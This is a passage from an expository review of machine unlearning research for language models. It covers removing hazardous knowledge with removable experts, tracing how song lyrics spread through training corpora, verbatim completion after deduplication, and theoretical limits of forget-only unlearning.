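A method can match data filtering without removing much of the model's ability to predict the forget data. In a smaller test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues filtered out stories about deadlines. The filtered model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training, presumably because stories on other topics teach most of the same language. The GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through.

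### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

Most existing models don't confine forget data to its own part of the model, and nobody knows exactly where they store a given fact. *LACUNA* (2026) uses masks to write six groups of personal data into six separate sets of parameters in test models, so the location of each group is known. Researchers can then check whether an unlearning method changes the parameters that hold the data it is meant to remove.

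Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move hazardous knowledge to a new place in a finished model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. The layers of these models contain many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. REX has three steps:

1. Find the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text. Copy them as new, removable experts, and weaken the originals.
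2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text only the original ones, while both train the router. Two extra losses steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them.
3. Delete the new experts, then apply a light form of RMU to what remains.

The last step is necessary because the original experts forget only part of the hazardous knowledge, and training in the second step leaves the attention layers and other shared parameters unchanged. REX therefore combines a partition with ordinary unlearning, which still has to separate hazardous knowledge from the rest inside shared parameters.

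Jin and colleagues tested REX on much larger models than the earlier studies used. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, deleting the new experts lowered WMDP biology accuracy by 48.4 points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than three points. After further training on 250 million tokens, biology accuracy rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. In a model unlearned with RMU alone, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%.

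In REX, however, the developer reattaches the removable experts for this further training, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that the training brings back. The developer then deletes them again before release. An attacker who fine-tunes the released model would not have these experts, so the small rise to 42.8% does not show that the model would resist the attacker's training equally well.

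## Does the forget text tell us everything that has to be removed?

Every method described so far, from token masks to removable modules, needs someone to specify the text to forget. Real requests are usually less exact. A songwriter who wants a model to stop reciting a song can supply the lyrics, but not a list of the web pages, reviews and forum posts from which the model learned them. Even a complete list of copies may not be enough, because a model can piece a text together from near-copies. The correct result of a deletion also depends on the retained data.

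### How a song's words spread through a corpus

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, use the term "corpus footprint" for all the text that could support a model's recitation of a work. They measure part of it by looking for exact matches between the work and a training corpus. For a work w of m words, the coverage at length N is:

$$\text{coverage}_N(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\left[\,\text{word } j \text{ lies in a run of at least } N \text{ words that occurs in the corpus}\,\right]$$

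Suppose a lyric runs "we danced all night and never told a soul why". One document in the corpus contains "danced all night and never", and another contains "all night and never told". If we match five-word sequences, the matches cover six of the lyric's ten words, so coverage is 60%. If we match six-word sequences, coverage is zero.

The pop song "Never Gonna Give You Up" has 94.2% coverage at five words and 56.4% at 25 words in a training mix for Olmo 3, an open family of language models. The matches come from at least 147 documents. Jha and colleagues found the song's words in pages of lyrics, but also in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programmer's answer that used them as filler text, and a food review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. A developer who deleted only the lyrics pages would leave the other documents in the data.

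Songs can spread this way within weeks. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024. In a January 2025 web crawl, it already had 100% coverage at 50 words, and some of those long runs appeared at least 10,000 times.

New songs can also quote older text. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the Olmo 3 mix was complete, yet about 20% of its words are in runs of seven or more words that also appear in the mix, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A search for the song's lyrics therefore finds the poem, which nobody asked to remove.

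Coverage can understate or overstate copying. A changed capital letter or line break is enough to hide a match, but a large corpus contains many five-word runs from almost any English text. Of the 4,663 works that Jha and colleagues checked, 98.6% had at least one five-word match. The 25-word figure is therefore better evidence of copying.

A match also does not prove that the model learned the words from that document. The passages a model recites best, such as choruses, tend to have the most matches. But Llama-3.1-8B also gave a high probability to parts of the chorus of "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, which came out after the model did. The prompt already contained nearly the same lines, so the model only had to repeat them, and deleting training data cannot prevent this kind of recitation.

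### From a request to a forget set

Jha and colleagues built CleanSlate, a benchmark of 50 books and 4,616 songs from the US charts, to test how well a developer can turn a request into a forget set. For each passage, they give the model 100 characters and calculate the probability it assigns to the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least 0.001. Each request names 50 works that the model can partly recite (38 for one model), and they use the remaining works to measure collateral damage.

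They compared three ways of building the forget set:

- **BM25** is a standard search method that ranks text by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Jha and colleagues ran it on the Olmo 3 mix and on a sample of Olmo 3's main pretraining data.
- **Exact matching** finds the longest strings that the requested work shares with the Olmo 3 mix, and takes passages around them.
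- **The test passages** are the passages from the requested works that the benchmark later uses for scoring. They show what happens when the search problem disappears.

The table gives average results for six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all unlearned with SimNPO. The general score is the average change on six tests in subjects such as maths, reading and code.

| Forget set | Passages in it | Cut in extractable passages, requested works | Cut in extractable passages, other works | General score, points |
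|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 2,432–3,028 | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
| BM25, Olmo 3 mix | 4,839–6,381 | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Exact matching | 4,442–6,187 | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| Test passages | 8,084–67,323 | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

With the retrieved forget sets, the models lost slightly more of the other works than of the requested ones. With the test passages, they lost nearly everything they could recite from the requested works and most of what they could recite from the other works. Their accuracy on factual questions about the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep, also fell by 6.5 points on average and by 21.9 points in Qwen3-8B.

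The averages don't show how much the models differed. The retrieved sets cut Llama-3.1-8B's extractable passages by 17–29% in the requested works and by 51–56% in other works. Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B barely changed. Only Olmo-3-32B showed the intended pattern, with a clearly larger cut in the requested works (43–45%) than in the others (31–36%).

The forget sets differed in size, and every SimNPO run made one pass through the data, so a larger set also meant more updates. For Olmo-3-32B, the set of test passages was about 25 times as large as the smallest retrieved set. But size does not explain all of the differences in removal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the BM25 set from the Olmo 3 mix had more than twice as many passages as the one from the pretraining sample, yet unlearning with it removed less of the requested works (16.7% against 28.9%). In Olmo-3-7B, the set of test passages was only 1.7 times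 as large as the BM25 set from the mix, but the share removed rose from 1.5% to 100%.

The content of the retrieved sets probably matters too. BM25 returns segments of up to 2,000 characters, and Jha and colleagues cut passages from the whole segment. If the segment is a food review that contains one line of a chorus, the model is mostly trained to forget the review.

### The same forget set with another method

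Jha and colleagues then reused the same forget sets with UNDIAL, the method that trains a model to imitate adjusted probabilities. The table shows averages across Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, so its SimNPO figures differ from the averages across all six models.

| Forget set | SimNPO, requested | SimNPO, other | UNDIAL, requested | UNDIAL, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining sample | 10.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% | 83.5% |
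| BM25, Olmo 3 mix | 6.8% | 20.1% | 92.9% | 86.5% |
| Exact matching | 7.9% | 20.6% | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| Test passages | 100.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 84.1% |

In Olmo-3-7B, the BM25 set from the pretraining sample cut the requested passages by 1.0% with SimNPO and by 97.8% with UNDIAL, so the small effect under SimNPO depended on the unlearning method, not just the forget set. With the test passages, UNDIAL also preserved general ability much better, with the average score rising by 0.1 points compared with a fall of 5.1 under SimNPO.

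The two methods also ran at different strengths. SimNPO made one pass with the forget loss weighted one-eighth as much as the retain loss, whereas UNDIAL made two passes with equal weights. A stronger SimNPO run might have removed more with the retrieved sets. RMU gave erratic results on the same data. With the BM25 set from the pretraining sample, it removed 97% of the requested passages from Llama-3.1-8B and cut its general score by 38.5 points, but it removed almost nothing from the other two models.

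No combination in these tests was selective. Jha and colleagues attribute the damage to other works to shared text, since the same documents and phrases can support many songs. But the model may also have become worse at continuing lyrics of any kind, because the retain set contained only Wikitext passages and the retain loss therefore did nothing to protect lyrics. WMDP unlearning with Wikitext similarly damaged subjects close to the forget data.

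The threshold makes such a general decline look large. A hundred characters is about 25 tokens, so a passage with a probability of 0.01 has an average token probability of about 0.83. If that average drops to just below 0.76, the passage no longer counts as extractable. Jha and colleagues do not report a test with a forget set of unrelated songs, which would help to separate the two explanations by showing how much recitation disappears when the forget set contains no text from the requested works.

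### Deleting every match and retraining

Searching for copies after training leaves open how much the search has missed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, instead deleted the matches from the training data and trained new models from scratch:

1. Train a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
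2. Take the first 50 tokens of every training document. Give the model 25 of them and let it continue with the most likely token at each step. Keep the sequence if the next 25 tokens are exactly right. The main model, with 1.6 billion parameters, completed 151,598 sequences this way.
3. Slide a 50-token window over the training data, and delete the window if it shares any n-gram with one of those sequences.
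4. Train a new model on what is left, and test it on the same sequences.

When n is 50, the filter deletes only exact copies, and at smaller values it also deletes partial matches. The table gives the results for the main model.

| Shortest match deleted | Training tokens kept | Completed word for word | Completed with up to five tokens of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% | 53.9% |
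| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% | 14.9% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| 5 tokens | 69% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

After every exact copy was deleted, the new model could still complete about 40% of the sequences. The share was similar for models from 774 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but 48% for the smallest model. For sequences of 100 tokens, the share was 43%.

Liu and colleagues picked a few of these sequences at random, searched the training data for similar text, and found near-copies of all of them. One sequence quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Another page quotes the same sentence but replaces "speedy and public" with dots, which breaks the 50-token match. Advertisements for essay-writing services repeat one template and change only the essay title.

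With the five-token filter, most of what remained followed a predictable pattern, such as the alphabet or the ten times table. A model can continue these without having memorised any particular page. Liu and colleagues found no case where the model composed a removed text without a near-copy or a pattern to work from.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-copy version with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. They removed 1,000 sequences that an earlier model had memorised, and the new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the memorised texts they found were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

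These percentages would probably be much lower for private information. Liu and colleagues tested only sequences that a model had already memorised, taken from the openings of web pages, where standard text is common. An address that appears in a single document has no near-copies from which a model could learn it.

### How near-copies add up

A model can combine incomplete copies. Take the sentence "the key is under the third flowerpot" and three damaged versions of it, in which stars replace the missing words:

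- the key \*\*\* under the \*\*\* flowerpot
- the \*\*\* is under \*\*\* third flowerpot
- \*\*\* key is \*\*\* the third \*\*\*

None of the versions shares three consecutive words with the original sentence, so a trigram filter would keep them all. But together they contain every pair of neighbouring words in it.

Liu and colleagues tested this idea on recent texts of about 250 tokens, including a newspaper article and a blog post. They made 2,000 damaged copies of each and trained existing models on them. Even when they replaced every second token with a random one, a model with only 500 million parameters learned to recite the target text. Randomly changing capital letters also often worked, because it changes how the text splits into tokens. Cutting the text into pieces of 25 tokens mostly failed. Larger models were generally better at recovering the original.

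*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how much each altered copy of a text contributes to memorization of the original. It inserts ten versions of an artificial text into training data and tests how well an observer can tell that the model has seen the original. With four tokens replaced in each altered version, the AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten identical copies. With about a third of the tokens replaced, it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy.

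This is a problem for filters that make different mistakes on different copies. If a token filter misses the name in one document and the address in another, the model may learn both and connect them through the words the documents share.

### What counts as removed?

No value of n in the experiments gives a good definition of removed text. A 50-token rule counts the Sixth Amendment as removed while near-copies remain in the training data. A five-token rule deletes almost a third of the training data, and the model can still complete some of the removed text. The five-token rule deletes so much partly because Liu and colleagues removed more than 150,000 sequences at once. A request to remove one song would delete far less, but it could still delete the poem that the song quotes.

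N-gram overlap scores between forget and retain sets, such as those Dang and colleagues calculated for WMDP, have the same weakness. They do not show whether a few retained documents together contain a whole passage from the forget set.

Researchers usually judge unlearning by comparison with a model retrained without the forget set. Liu and colleagues trained such a model, and it still recited 40% of the removed sequences, but by this standard it has unlearned them perfectly. An unlearning method that stopped all recitation would be further from the standard, although the person who requested the removal would probably prefer it.

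*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) treats removal and suppression as separate aims. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the model's parameters, while suppression prevents unwanted outputs. Retraining is a natural standard for removal, but CleanSlate measures suppression, so a retrained model might not score well on it.

A developer could try to reconcile the two aims by adding every near-copy to the forget set. Retraining would then stop most of the recitation, as the stricter filters did. But someone would have to decide which near-copies to include, and some are in documents that there is good reason to keep, such as a legal textbook that quotes the Constitution. TOFU avoids this problem because its authors are invented and no other documents quote them. Results on TOFU are therefore of little help in deciding how to handle a famous song.

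Retraining can also produce different models. Liu and colleagues trained the main model five times on the same data without exact copies. The five runs completed similar shares of the sequences, averaging 41%, but only 22.5% of the sequences were completed in all five. For many texts, then, whether the "correct" model recites them depends on chance.

### One model, two correct answers

Even a complete forget set may not contain enough information to calculate the right update. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are methods of this kind when used without a retain loss.

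Suppose the "model" is just the median of its training data. One dataset is −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 and another is 0, 0, 0, 10, 10. Both have a median of 0, so training gives the same model. Someone now asks to delete two of the zeros:

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | −10, −10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 |
| Trained model | 0 | 0 |
| Data to forget | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Retrained model | −10 | 10 |

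The unlearning method receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so it must produce the same result. If that result is −10, it is correct for dataset A and off by 20 for dataset B. If the method leaves the model at 0, it is off by 10 for both. A better algorithm cannot solve this, because only the retained data distinguishes the two cases.

The general theorem rests on these assumptions:

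- The method sees only the trained model and the forget set.
- It has to work for every dataset and for every request up to a certain size.
- Its output must have nearly the same probability distribution as if it had started from the retrained model with nothing to forget. A number ε limits the difference, and ε = 0 means that the distributions are identical.
- When there is nothing to forget, it must leave a model almost unchanged. Without this condition, a method could pass by always returning the same useless model.
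- The learning algorithm has collisions like the one above, in which different datasets give the same model but the retrained models are far apart.

The proof is short for two datasets. Draw a circle around each retrained model, small enough that the circles do not overlap. Let u be the highest probability that the method, with nothing to forget, moves a retrained model out of its circle. Since the unlearned model cannot be in both circles at once, it must lie outside at least one of them at least half the time. Radić and colleagues measure the difference between distributions with the Rényi divergence. In its version of order 2, an event with probability u under one distribution can have a probability of at most e<sup>ε/2</sup>√u under the other. Therefore:

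$$\frac{1}{2} \le e^{\varepsilon/2}\sqrt{u} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \log\frac{1}{4u}$$

ε must be at least 3.2 if u is 1%, and at least 7.8 if u is 0.01%. A method that more reliably leaves models unchanged when there is nothing to delete therefore has a weaker guarantee when there is something to delete. The full theorem also covers larger groups of datasets and trained models that are similar but not identical. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a common linear classifier, deleting a single example can leave the retrained models any distance apart, so no finite ε covers every case.

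### What the model would have to remember

The theorem would not apply to a model that stored its whole training set, because the unlearning method could read the retained data from the model. Radić and colleagues calculate how much a model has to store. In one example, a classifier labels every number above a threshold as positive and stores only the lowest positive example. If that example must be forgotten, the classifier needs the next lowest one, and a request to forget more examples may require one that is much higher.

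After ordinary training on 200 examples spread over 204,800 possible positions, the classifier can hold as little as 10 bits of information about its data. It needs about 1,000 bits to support requests of up to 100 deletions almost exactly. In a ridge regression case, all the fitted coefficients are zero and contain no information about the data, but the information needed for unlearning grows in proportion to the number of examples.

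The theorem does not prove that forget-only unlearning fails in language models. Two different corpora rarely produce exactly the same language model, and large models memorise a lot of their training text. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning method could use that memory. A method can also succeed on particular requests, or by a looser standard than matching a retrained model.

"Red Terror" shows how a similar ambiguity could arise with text. Suppose one corpus contains both the song and the poem, and another contains only the song. A model retrained without the song should still be able to recite the poem in the first case but not in the second. The forget set contains the same lyrics in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A retain set would help only if it included the poem, which a small sample of Wikipedia articles probably would not.

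### The order of training

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) examine the opposite case, where the same data produces different models. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, one after another. One dataset taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and they varied its position from first to last. They then used the same method to make every model forget that dataset.

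Gradient ascent on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusal data came first in training, but by only 2.9 when it came last. With NPO, the drops were 2.2 and 0.7. Models usually forgot the data most slowly when they had learned it last. The side effects also depended on the order, and changes in accuracy on school maths problems differed by more than 20 points between orders.

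Yu and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, gradient ascent makes the gap between two such models grow exponentially. If each step widens the gap by 5%, 100 steps make it about 130 times as wide. At most one of the two models can then be close to a given retrained model.

Arguably, each model should have its own target, retrained in the same order without the forget set, so the models could diverge and both still be right. But a method given only the forget set and the current model has no record of that order. Yu and colleagues did not test which order brings a model closest to retraining, so their experiments show that the results differ, but not how far each one is from its target.
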